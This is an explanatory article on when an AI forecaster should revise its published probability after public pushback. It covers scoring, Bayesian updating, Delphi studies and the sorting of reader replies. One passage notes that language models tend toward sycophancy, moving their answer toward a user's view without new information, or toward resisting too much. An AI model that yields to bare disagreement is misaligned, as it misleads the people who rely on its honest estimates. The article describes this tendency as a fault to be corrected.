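# When an AI forecaster should revise its stated confidence in response to public pushback

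## AI forecasters, their published probabilities and the pushback they meet

An AI forecaster is an AI system that publishes probabilities for events whose outcomes will later be known, such as whether a party wins an election, a bill becomes law, a price crosses some level, or an experiment replicates. AI forecasters mostly do what researchers call judgmental forecasting. They read news and documents, compare the case with similar past ones, and settle on a number. Statistical forecasting, by contrast, fits a model to tables of past numbers. Until recently, people did nearly all judgmental forecasting. The best of them, known as superforecasters, are a small group with long records of beating other entrants in forecasting tournaments.

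Readers often push back publicly on a published probability, saying that it is too high, too low or badly reasoned. Some of this pushback includes a document or an argument, but much of it is bare disagreement, meaning a verdict or a rival number with no evidence or argument. An AI forecaster can read thousands of these replies and change its number within minutes, so whoever runs it needs a rule for which replies should change the forecast, and by how much.

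### How an AI forecaster arrives at a number

Most AI forecasters combine a general-purpose language model with a scaffold, a program that takes the model through a research process. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) divides such a system into a policy that picks the next step, a set of permitted actions, tools, a memory, and a readout that turns the final state into a forecast. The simplest systems take a single step, in which the only permitted action is to output a number. Research agents, at the other end of the range, search the open web and keep adding evidence.

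*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one design in which several agents research the same question separately. Each agent runs a series of searches, basing each new query on the earlier results, and finishes with a probability and its written reasoning. A supervisor agent then reads all the reasoning, looks for disagreements, and runs further searches to settle them, often for a base rate (how frequently such things happen) or a doubtful fact. A statistical correction then adjusts the resulting probability.

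Each layer corrects a known weakness. Single runs are unstable, since one may miss the key article and another may use the wrong base rate. Averaging many runs removes much of that noise. The correction is needed because language models hedge toward 50%, and may give 60% to an event that deserves 85%. When Alur and colleagues asked a model to read all the forecasts and weigh them into one, the result was less accurate than a plain average because the model gave too much weight to outlying opinions. Accuracy improved once the supervisor had to look up the disputed points instead of judging between opinions. Those opinions came from other agents, not the public, but a model facing many conflicting public replies is in much the same position.

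Most winners of the bot tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, combine several forecasts, calibrate afterwards and cap extreme values, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. Winners used about 1.7 distinct research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the other entrants.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Alexander (2026) asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Its answer, 7%, took five minutes and cost $8, and came with reasons and 212 sources. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question's ambiguous wording.

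FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic are among the main companies that specialise in building AI forecasters. Their forecasts also appear in other people's work. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, compares the three companies' forecasts with those of academic experts and the Metaculus crowd in *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). The report's companion page, *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), gives each system's reasoning and the date of each forecast, and still lists questions that have been resolved or annulled.

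Critics can challenge the reasoning an AI forecaster publishes, but refuting part of it may not undermine the forecast, because the probability may not depend on that part. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cautions that an agent can produce a coherent reasoning trace whose steps do not support its conclusion.

### Reading and scoring a probability

A forecast of 20% means that, among many cases with similar evidence, about one in five should turn out Yes. Only a long record can test this, because a single event can't confirm or refute the forecast. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, however. If a third of all questions end in Yes, a forecaster who answers 33% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are useless because they don't show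 which events are more likely.

The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0, and lower is better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by shading their number. If the evidence warrants a probability *p* and the forecaster publishes *q*, the expected score is worse than the best attainable by exactly (*q* − *p*)².

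Evidence is easiest to add up in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or log odds of −1.39, and 50% is log odds of 0. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the event will happen divided by its probability if the event will not. An observation with a ratio of 4 adds ln 4 = 1.39 to the log odds, which raises 20% to 50%. A ratio of 1 adds nothing, however forcefully the observation is presented. Only independent pieces of evidence add up like this, so a second copy of the same news report adds nothing. The correction for hedging also uses log odds and moves them away from zero. For instance, multiplying them by 1.5 turns 70% into 78%.

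The discussion so far leaves out how strongly existing evidence keeps a probability from changing. Suppose one coin has been tossed ten thousand times and landed heads half the time. Nothing is known about a second coin, and every degree of bias is equally likely. The probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. If each coin is then tossed once and lands heads, the probability stays at 50% for the tested coin but rises to 67% for the unknown one. The same observation had a likelihood ratio of about 1 for the tested coin and 2 for the unknown one.

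A probability is firm if further evidence would not move it far. This has little to do with how close it is to 0 or 100%. The tested coin's 50% is very firm, while a 95% forecast that rests on one unconfirmed report is not. Firmness also depends on the kind of evidence. Alur and colleagues describe a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, on whether the AI model Grok 4 would appear before the end of 2025. On 27 June Elon Musk, whose company was building the model, announced that it would be released just after 4 July, and the market's odds jumped to between 95 and 99%. A thousand optimistic comments from strangers should not have had that effect. If a forecaster publishes only the number, readers have to guess which kind of news would change it.

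### How accurate the forecasts are

How much a critic's opinion should count depends partly on how good the original forecast was. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. The top system in its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came from Cassi AI, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the human benchmark. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41, which is too high to reject equality. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. These questions require more judgment about one-off events than the benchmark's other questions, which it generates from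 data series.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains the benchmark's index, on which perfect foresight would score 100 and always forecasting 50% would score 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8, all far from perfect. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% probability to each of a series of events that all then happened, which is a Brier score of about 0.097.

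The comparison relies on a statistical adjustment, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and people and machines answered different questions. The institute concedes that this adjustment grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some questions meant to test judgment can be answered by looking up data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and that top systems may partly be repackaging market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but its point about looking up data is easy to check and seems fair.

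Metaculus' FutureEval tournament avoids the problem of the old baseline by giving professional forecasters and bots the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reported that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what actually happened, so a gap of 0.26 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about a quarter of one per cent lower than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03 points, or a probability about 18% lower.

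Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots also trailed the professionals, by 12.08 points.

Accuracy on ordinary questions may not carry over to other kinds. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions (if this party wins, how likely is a market crash?) about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. Alexander also writes that forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress year after year, and cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 as an example. Leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous prize problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. A reader who objected at the time that 5% was far too low might well have had reasons.

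Readers can also fill more mundane gaps. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, notes that the agents cannot always open web pages that people can read, sometimes misapply probability, and are at times too confident in their own reasoning. A reader can help by pasting in the text of a page that the system failed to load.

### Two ways to mishandle an objection

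A forecaster under-reacts to an objection when it revises its probability less than the information in the objection justifies, and over-reacts when it revises more. Over-reaction in the direction of a user's view is usually called sycophancy. Language models are prone to both errors when challenged, with some yielding too easily and others resisting too much.

Two questions from Bright Line Watch show how hard it is to tell the situations apart from the numbers alone. The Metaculus crowd can stand in for the critics, although nobody designed the questions to test pushback. The first asked whether a senior American military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post in 2025–2026. The crowd gave this a 7% chance. FutureSearch gave 99% and Preseen 100%, because both had found that Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for Congress within six months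 of active duty. Metaculus then resolved the question as Yes. If FutureSearch had moved halfway to the crowd's forecast, it would have published 53%, and its Brier score would have been 0.22 instead of 0.0001. Mantic gave 24%, with a rationale that did not mention Lacore. A reply linking to her candidacy would have been very useful to Mantic, whose Brier score would have been 0.58 if it had ignored the reply and stayed at 24%.

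The other question was whether any state would lose its anti-SLAPP law, which protects people against lawsuits meant to silence them. The crowd gave this a 3% chance and Preseen 98%. Preseen based its forecast on a reading of existing evidence that Bright Line Watch did not find sufficient to recommend a Yes. If the question ends in No, staying at 98% will score 0.96, while adopting the crowd's number would have scored 0.0009 (lower is better).

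An AI system's forecast was 92 points above the crowd's in one case and 95 points above it in the other, but the right responses were probably opposite. The cases differed because of a candidate's filing and the details of a question's criteria. Such details mattered across the whole set. The correlation between the crowd and the median AI forecast was only 0.30 for 2025–2026, when systems and crowd could disagree about whether something that had already happened met the criteria, compared with 0.88 for 2027–2028, when no such dispute was possible.

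Refusing ever to revise wastes what other people know. Alur and colleagues gave their system the prices from prediction markets on a set of 76 questions. Without search, its Brier score improved from 0.116 to 0.103, yet the bare price scored 0.096, so the model would have done better simply to copy it. With search, the score improved from 0.085 to 0.075, and copying the price would have made it worse. Outside opinion helped in both cases, and how far to follow it depended on what the system had already found out for itself. (A market price, with money behind it, is of course a much better class of opinion than a comment thread.)

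Whether a forecaster does better by always meeting its critics halfway or by never revising depends on how often the critics are informed. Suppose the forecaster says 10% and its critics say 70%. In some share *s* of such disputes, the critics know something that fully justifies 70%, and in the rest they know nothing new and 10% was right. If error is the squared difference between the stated probability and the justified one, never revising gives an error of zero when the critics are uninformed and 0.6² = 0.36 when they are informed, or 0.36*s* on average. Going halfway, to 40%, gives an error of 0.3² = 0.09 every time. The two policies tie if critics are informed in one dispute out of four.

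The best fixed rule does somewhat better. It moves the forecast a fraction *s* of the distance, for a loss of 0.36*s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.0675 in the same example. A forecaster who could tell the informed disputes from the others would lose nothing. Real disputes do not come in two pure types and nobody sorts them perfectly, so some loss is unavoidable, but it could be well below 0.0675. For comparison, Alur and colleagues report a gap of 0.034 between superforecasters and the general public on the original ForecastBench questions.

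Splitting the difference also has no natural stopping point. If the same critics repeat the same complaint, the forecast goes from 10% to 40%, then to 55%, then to 62.5%, without any new information.

### A bill, a forecast and 400 replies

In an invented case, an AI forecaster publishes a 30% probability that a bill before a legislature will become law by 30 June. The forecast draws 400 voluntary replies. Twelve link to the same report of a committee vote, 38 make an argument, and 350 only state disagreement. The median probability given in the replies is 80%. The operator also asked a random sample of 200 readers the same question before they saw the forecast, and their median answer was 60%.

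## Collecting feedback in Delphi rounds

The 400 people who replied about the bill had already seen the 30% forecast, and many had probably read earlier replies as well, so the operator can't tell what they would have said on their own. The Delphi method avoids this problem by having participants answer separately before they see an anonymous summary of the group's answers. They can then revise their own. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the method in the early 1950s for questions that experts could only estimate.

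### How a Delphi study works

In the first Delphi experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The experiment stayed secret for about ten years, until Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described it in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, and their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. They completed five questionnaires at roughly weekly intervals, with interviews after the first and third. By the end, the largest answer was only about three times the smallest, as Brown (1968) reports in *Delphi Process*. Nobody could check the true number, so the experiment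 didn't show whether the answers became more accurate as they converged.

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, list four components of the Delphi method: anonymity, iteration, controlled feedback and statistical aggregation. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, explains most of them as remedies for the faults of meetings. Anonymity weakens the influence of dominant people, since how much someone talks has little to do with how much they know. Controlled feedback keeps out irrelevant talk by showing participants only a summary prepared by the organiser. Statistical aggregation, usually by taking the median, eases the pressure to conform because participants don't all have to agree. Iteration lets people answer again, and because the answers are anonymous, nobody has to back down in public.

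Brown follows one question, the size of the world's population in 2000, through four questionnaires. In the first, each panellist gives a number and rates their own competence on the question from 1 to 4. The organiser calculates the median and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. In the second, the organiser shows the panellists these figures and asks them to reconsider and give reasons. Those with low estimates mention the spread of birth control, for example, and those with high estimates mention medical advances that would reduce deaths. In the third, the organiser presents the new figures with the reasons from both sides, and asks which arguments the panellists find unconvincing and why. In the fourth, the organiser adds these counter-arguments and asks for a final number. The median of the final numbers is the group's answer.

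Some organisers concentrate on the unusual answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which organisers invite panellists whose numbers fall outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider them.

### Who changes their mind, and whether it helps

Dalkey's team tested whether revision improves accuracy by asking students questions with known answers that they were unlikely to know, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. After the first round, the students saw the median and quartiles of the group's answers and answered again. The group's median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and it stayed the same on 80. So 64% of the changes were improvements, although the average gain was small.

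Dalkey explained the gain by dividing the participants on each question into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts tended to be more accurate initially. Suppose the true value is 100, six people say 110 and four say 160, which makes the average 130. If the six keep their answers and the four move to 130, the average falls to 118. But if the true value is 160, the same change makes the group less accurate. The method therefore works only if the holdouts are usually better informed.

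Dalkey recognised that the explanation was incomplete. The whole group was more accurate than its holdouts on 94 questions before the feedback and on 125 afterwards. Movement toward the middle can't account for that, so some participants had probably drawn on knowledge they had not used the first time. Even so, how far people moved depended much more on their distance from the median than on their distance from the truth, so someone with a correct minority view was under almost as much pressure to move as someone who was wrong.

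Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue that a panel gains accuracy only if those further from the truth change their opinions more than those closer to it. Confidence could produce this pattern if better-informed panellists were also more confident, but Bolger and Wright warn that other panellists may read confidence as a sign of status when it is a poor guide to expertise. Evidence on whether less confident panellists change their opinions more is mixed. An earlier study of Australian rules football forecasts, by Bolger, Stranieri, Wright and Yearwood, supported the idea, but Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, found no such relationship in their experiment.

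"Virtuous opinion change" here means a change that makes an answer more accurate. The researchers recruited 252 people online and asked each for ten yes-or-no forecasts, such as whether Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Participants gave an answer, a reason and a confidence level. They then saw 6 to 18 answers, with reasons, that other people had given earlier, and could revise their own. The researchers chose these answers so that two-thirds always disagreed with the participant.

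Participants rarely revised their answers, changing just over one in ten even in the groups that changed most. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not improve overall. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but not more accurately overall.

The majority was fixed to oppose whatever the participant had said, so a participant who always followed it would have reversed all ten answers. Its verdict carried no information about the outcome, and only the reasons could help. They may have helped a little. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right were equal in number, but more of the first answers were right than wrong, so people abandoned wrong answers at a somewhat higher rate.

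The comments under a published forecast can create a similar majority. If mainly people who disagree reply, most replies will oppose the forecast whether or not it is right.

Bolger and colleagues point out that opinions change much more in real Delphi surveys than in their study. The study's yes-or-no format may partly explain the difference, because participants couldn't record small changes. A reader who gives a probability can move from 80% to 70%.

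### Feeding back medians or reasons

A median is easy to calculate and read, but it also gives people a number to move to. In Dalkey's experiments, far more participants than expected moved their estimates exactly to the nearest quartile shown in the feedback. Dalkey suggested telling participants only where they stood in the group, for instance that 80% of the others had given lower numbers, so that they would have a reason to reconsider but no specific number to adopt.

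Sharing reasons should work better than sharing only statistics, because panelists can use reasons to judge who is right as well as see who is outnumbered. Experimental support for this is uneven. Dalkey found that a group that wrote and exchanged reasons was no more accurate than one that saw only statistics. The questions may explain this result, since a student guessing the number of telephones in Africa has few good reasons to offer.

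Later studies were more favourable. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1974 experiment by Best in which a Delphi group that received both statistics and reasons was more accurate than one that received only statistics. They also report that *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005), a study of the influence of majorities, expertise and confidence, found either form of feedback better than none. In 2011, however, Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing found that groups whose members saw one another's estimates were no more accurate than people working alone.

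Gürçay and colleagues suspected that those groups had lacked reasons. In their experiment, students estimated 16 quantities, such as the percentage of American land that Texas occupies. Some answered twice on their own. Others saw the estimates and confidence ratings of a group of eight to ten people, discussed them in an online chat for 90 seconds, and then answered again. The students who worked alone did not significantly improve on any question the second time, while those who had a discussion improved on 12 of the 16. Since the discussion groups saw numbers and reasons together, we can't tell from the experiment how much the reasons contributed.

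Reasons also give an AI forecaster something to check, which a median of 80% does not. None of these experiments measured this advantage. If a reader writes that the committee has voted, the forecaster can check whether it has, as the supervisor in Alur and colleagues' system does with disputed points.

### More agreement than accuracy

The main criticism of Delphi is that it produces agreement more reliably than accuracy. Brown describes a 1964 experiment in which RAND staff answered almanac questions. One group received feedback over four rounds, while a control group answered twice without any. The feedback group reached closer agreement, but its second-round medians were no more accurate than the control group's. Similarly, in Dalkey's data, the spread of answers shrank by more than the error did, so a given amount of agreement meant a larger error after feedback than before it.

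In *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. Many years later there was still little evidence to settle the matter. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* reports that validation studies are scarce and often leave out the conditions that matter.

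Defenders of Delphi can reply that agreement was never the aim. Dalkey notes that a wide spread may remain at the end and that the median still represents everyone. Defenders can also compare Delphi with the meeting that an organisation would usually hold instead. In one of Dalkey's experiments, groups using questionnaires were more accurate on 13 questions and groups meeting face to face on 7, a difference that chance could explain. In a study that Brown and Dalkey both describe, Robert Campbell had business students forecast 16 economic series. The Delphi groups did better on 13 of them, and the groups using ordinary methods did better on 2.

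These results are reasonable evidence that Delphi works better than an unstructured meeting, but weaker evidence that it works better than the simpler option of asking people separately, once, and taking the median. An AI forecaster that collects opinions in rounds should therefore record the first-round median and later check whether the second round improved on it. It should not become more confident merely because its readers now agree.

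### Language models as panellists and facilitators

Several recent studies have used language models as Delphi panellists. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) also used a model as the organiser. Each panel consisted of five copies of the same model, instructed to answer as particular experts, such as a malware engineer or an intelligence analyst. Another copy summarised the arguments for higher and lower values without saying which panellist had made them.

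The panels estimated how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks. The two leading models in the study had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of tasks. This shows that the models could estimate well, but the test used a single round, so it does not show that feedback helped them.

Feedback brought simulated experts running on the same model closer to agreement. On questions about ransomware, they differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points at first and only 0.5 after seeing the summary. When the same expert role ran on two different models, the gap barely changed, from 4.8 points to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that first-round spread and disagreement between models are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

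Their finding is relevant to other studies that use simulated experts. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) replaces experts' comments with text from language models, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 virtual experts that all ran on one small model, GPT-4o-mini. The experts shared 40 job titles, and because they all used the same model, they probably supplied far fewer than 50 independent opinions.

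In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had three models separately forecast 202 real questions from a Metaculus tournament, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then forecast again. The researchers measured error by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so lower is better. When three different models had the same background information, the log loss of their median forecast fell from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4% (p = 0.017). When each model had different information, the improvement was about as large but not statistically significant. Forecasts from three copies of one model did not improve and, if anything, became slightly worse.

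The background information in this experiment consisted of short summaries of public Metaculus comments, written by Google's Gemini Pro 2.5, one of the three forecasting models. The summaries did not significantly improve the models' first forecasts. The largest estimated benefit was 0.038 in log loss, about the size of its standard error, so the comments may have been useless or moderately helpful. Schneider and Schramm suggest that the summaries may have lost important nuance or made the models overconfident. The same could happen to an AI forecaster that reads only a summary of its critics' comments.

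Written reasons can also show that people are answering different questions. On one of Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware questions, the models' estimates were far below those of human experts. The question concerned the amount paid by victims who paid, but the written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had started from the average over all successful attacks, including those where the victim paid nothing. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran the panels again, which largely closed the gap. Readers could disagree about a bill for a similar reason, if some of them think that passing one chamber is enough.

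*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) describes a method in which people do more of the work. An AI system uses a limited set of trusted sources to produce material for a small expert panel, and an expert facilitator checks that material before the panel sees it.

### A procedure for public feedback

A public AI forecaster could collect feedback in five steps:

1. Show the reader the question and the exact conditions for a Yes, and ask for a probability before showing the forecast.
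2. Require a reason, with a link if it depends on a document.
3. Show the forecast and a summary of the reasons for a higher and for a lower probability, without names, likes or the number of people behind each reason.
4. Invite the reader to revise once and to say which reason, if any, changed their mind.
5. Keep both probabilities, the reasons, and the time of each answer.

The first step matters most because readers can no longer give an independent opinion once they have seen the published number. Some will have already seen it elsewhere, so the form should ask about that and the operator should analyse those readers' answers separately. Requiring a reason will reduce the number of replies, but the people it puts off are likely to be those who would have disagreed without explaining why.

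Hiding the vote counts goes further than Dalkey's proposal to hide the median. Readers still see the arguments but can't see which view has the majority and follow it. The operator can still keep the counts, and needs account records to detect fake participants.

There is little reason to ask for more than one revision. In one of Dalkey's experiments, the answers were most accurate in the second round and became less accurate after that. Members of the public are also less likely than paid panellists to come back repeatedly.

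The summary needs an independent check because an AI forecaster that summarises objections to its own forecast may leave out the best ones or state them in a form it can easily answer. A different model or a person could write the summary, with links to the full replies so that respondents can point out mistakes. The forecaster should still read the original reasons whenever it can.

For the bill, the operator has already taken the first step by collecting estimates from a random sample of 200 readers, who gave a median of 60% before seeing the forecast. The next step is to ask them for their reasons. The operator would then send them a summary that mentions the report of the committee vote once, although 12 of the 400 voluntary replies link to it. The summary would also include the distinct arguments from the 38 replies that make one, and the forecaster's own case for 30%. The other 350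 replies add nothing to the summary, but the operator could ask those readers for their reasons.

If the sample's median fell from 60% toward 30% in the second round, the readers might have learned something the forecaster already knew, or they might only have moved toward a number they saw on the screen. Their stated reasons for changing would help show which had happened. If the median stayed at 60%, the most useful replies would come from readers who could say what was wrong with the case for 30%.

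### Where the public differs from an expert panel

Delphi organisers choose panellists for their knowledge, but replies to a forecast come from whoever decides to respond. This self-selection may explain why the median is 80% among the voluntary replies about the bill and 60% in the random sample. Random sampling reduces the problem, but most people sampled know little about the bill, and the sample may miss the few who have followed it closely.

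Dalkey's finding about holdouts may not carry over either. The students had no stake in the number of telephones in Africa, so those who kept their answers probably did so because they knew something. In a political dispute, people may keep their answers out of loyalty to a party, and some may want to influence the published number whether or not it is accurate. An operator shouldn't assume that readers who don't change their answers are better informed.

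Readers also drop out between rounds. If those who first said 80% don't return for the second round, the median can fall even though nobody has changed their mind. The operator should measure opinion change only among readers who answered in both rounds.

Events between rounds can also affect the answers. Lorenz and Fritz note that a three-round Delphi study with human experts typically takes three or four months, and a bill with a deadline of 30 June could pass or fail in that time. Even if the rounds are only a day apart, a vote between them could change everyone's answers. If the operator records the time of each answer, they can separate readers who revised before the news from those who revised after it.

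The AI forecaster makes the final judgment and its readers only advise it, whereas in a Delphi study the median of the last round is the group's answer. Psychologists have studied the same arrangement among people, with one judge who hears advice and then decides. Bolger and Wright report that such judges usually give too much weight to their own opinion relative to the advice.

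## Sorting replies and updating on new evidence and arguments

An AI forecaster should sort replies by what they contain before deciding how far to revise its forecast. People tend to give advice too little weight, but a forecaster that gave weight to every reply would change its number in response to complaints about its tone as well as to new information. Most replies fall into five classes.

| Class | Example | Response |
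|---|---|---|
| New fact | "The committee approved the bill yesterday", with a link | Verify it, check whether the forecast already used it, and update once |
| Argument that exposes an error | "Your base rate comes from the wrong kind of bill" | Recheck that step and recompute the forecast if it was wrong |
| Dispute over what the question means | "It passed the lower house, so the answer is Yes" | Reread the conditions for a Yes and correct whoever misread them |
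| Bare disagreement | "30% is ridiculous, it's at least 80%" | Record the number and weigh it together with the other opinions |
| Complaint about effects or tone | "Publishing this only helps the bill's opponents" | Answer it or change the presentation, but keep the probability |

One reply can contain several of these, so the forecaster should sort individual statements rather than whole replies. An insulting reply that mentions yesterday's committee vote still contains a fact worth checking. Most of the replies about the bill are bare disagreement, and how much weight they deserve depends on who holds the opinions and how independently those people formed them.

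Replies that supply new facts are probably the most valuable. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded what four search services returned for 150 prediction-market questions, every two days while the questions were open. Language models later made forecasts from the stored results. An AI judge that knew the outcomes then looked for the cause in cases where the models did much worse than the market price. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models never saw as to information they misread. On one question about an album's first-week sales, every search service returned projections of 46,000 units or fewer. The market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. A fan who followed the sales trackers could have given the forecaster the missing information.

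### Updating on a new fact

The forecaster should begin by opening the link and looking for the original source. Language models can be careless about this. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a question about a launch on which four models raised their forecasts to between 50 and 75%. Two of them cited a date window that someone had relayed on social media, and gave it more weight than newer guidance from the head of the programme, who expected the launch at the end of 2026 or later. (Deliberately fabricated evidence needs further defences.)

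The next step is to check whether the forecast already used the fact. Anything that happened after the forecast is new, but the forecast may already account for an older event. The published rationale doesn't reliably show what evidence the forecast used, so the forecaster should keep a list of the evidence behind each forecast. Several recent systems do something similar. For example, the agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) carries a probability and a structured summary of its evidence from one search to the next.

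If the fact is true and new, the forecaster estimates its likelihood ratio. For the bill, it could use comparable past bills. Suppose that 80% of those that became law had won committee approval by this stage, as had 40% of those that failed. The ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2. The log odds of 30% are −0.85, and adding ln 2 = 0.69 gives −0.15, which is a probability of 46%.

The 40% matters as much as the 80%. A reader who supports the bill will naturally think of approved bills that became law, but if approval were just as common among bills that failed, the vote would give the forecaster no reason to change its forecast.

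The update also depends on how likely the forecaster thought the news was. With these figures, the chance of committee approval was 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 52%. Without approval, the probability of the bill becoming law would have fallen to 12.5%. The average of 46% and 12.5%, weighted by the chances of approval and non-approval, is 30%, the original forecast. *Update Yourself Incrementally*, on Read the Sequences, gives the general rule that the probability a forecaster expects to hold, on average, after seeing the evidence must equal the one it holds now. Statisticians call this the martingale property. A forecaster that will raise its probability if the committee approves the bill must therefore be ready to lower it if the committee doesn't.

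Now suppose approval was almost certain in advance, with a 98% chance if the bill was going to become law and 87% if it wasn't. The ratio would be only 1.13, and the vote would raise the forecast from 30% to 33%. Readers may see the vote as dramatic news in either case.

Critics also choose which facts to send. Those who think 30% is too low will link to the committee's approval, but they have little reason to mention that the finance minister opposes the bill. The forecaster should search for evidence on the other side before updating. Tao and colleagues include such a search in their collection procedure, looking for reasons the likely outcome might not happen.

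### Counting the same fact twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only when the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, and public replies often are not. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) gives the derivation. Bayes' rule says that the odds after seeing evidence *E* equal the earlier odds times P(*E* | Yes)/P(*E* | No). If *E* consists of several independent pieces, this ratio is the product of their separate ratios. For a forecast of whether a bill will become law, independence means that among bills that become law, seeing one piece of evidence does not make another more or less likely, and that the same is true among bills that fail.

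The 12 links to the committee report fail this test. Once the report exists, readers will share it whether or not the bill becomes law, so each link after the first has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A forecaster that treated the links as 12 independent facts would multiply the odds by 2¹² = 4,096 and publish 99.9%. If the bill then failed, the forecast's Brier score would be about 0.999, compared with 0.21 for a forecast of 46%.

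In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a safeguard against this mistake. Their system shows a language model one piece of evidence at a time and asks how strongly it supports each possible answer. The model also labels the evidence's original source. The system keeps one item from each source and uses a fixed formula to combine these items with a base rate. Without the grouping by source, the average gap between the system's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.088 to 0.158, and its Brier score worsened from 0.206 to 0.230. The system became overconfident, as one would expect if it was counting the same information repeatedly.

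An AI forecaster can also count evidence twice by letting it influence the starting probability. Chen and colleagues forbid the model from looking at the collected evidence when it estimates the base rate, because the formula would then count that evidence again. The same problem arises if the forecaster uses a market price that has already risen on news of the committee vote and then adds the vote separately.

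Some reports only partly repeat evidence already in the forecast. Suppose the forecast accounts for the committee's approval, and a second article adds that the vote was unanimous. The forecaster should multiply its odds only by how much more common unanimity is among approved bills that become law than among approved bills that don't.

### Arguments that contain no new facts

A perfect reasoner would already have drawn every conclusion that follows from its evidence, so an argument without new facts could never change its mind. Real forecasters do only a limited amount of searching and thinking, so they can have all the relevant facts and still get the answer wrong.

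Tao and colleagues found a clear case in a question that asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a given week. All four models in the main comparison had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so the answer could be Yes only if the canal ran at exactly its maximum. Three of the models still gave this a chance of between 43 and 60%, while the market gave 6%. A reader who pointed out the arithmetic would have given the models no new information about the canal, but they should have cut their forecasts sharply in response.

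The forecaster should respond to such an argument by redoing the faulty step and everything that depends on it. It has no new observation to assign a likelihood ratio to. If it gave "a reader made a persuasive argument" a ratio of 2, it would reward good writing. It would also change its forecast too little when the argument exposed a serious mistake and too much when the argument was wrong.

Forecasts often start from the wrong base rate. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, models applied a gold coin's production time of several months to every Trump coin. Suppose the bill's forecaster started from a base rate of 20% and its other evidence raised this to 30%. If the correct base rate was 40%, the same evidence would give 53%, and the committee report would then raise the forecast to 70% instead of 46%. In this example, correcting the base rate changes the 30% forecast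 more than the committee report does.

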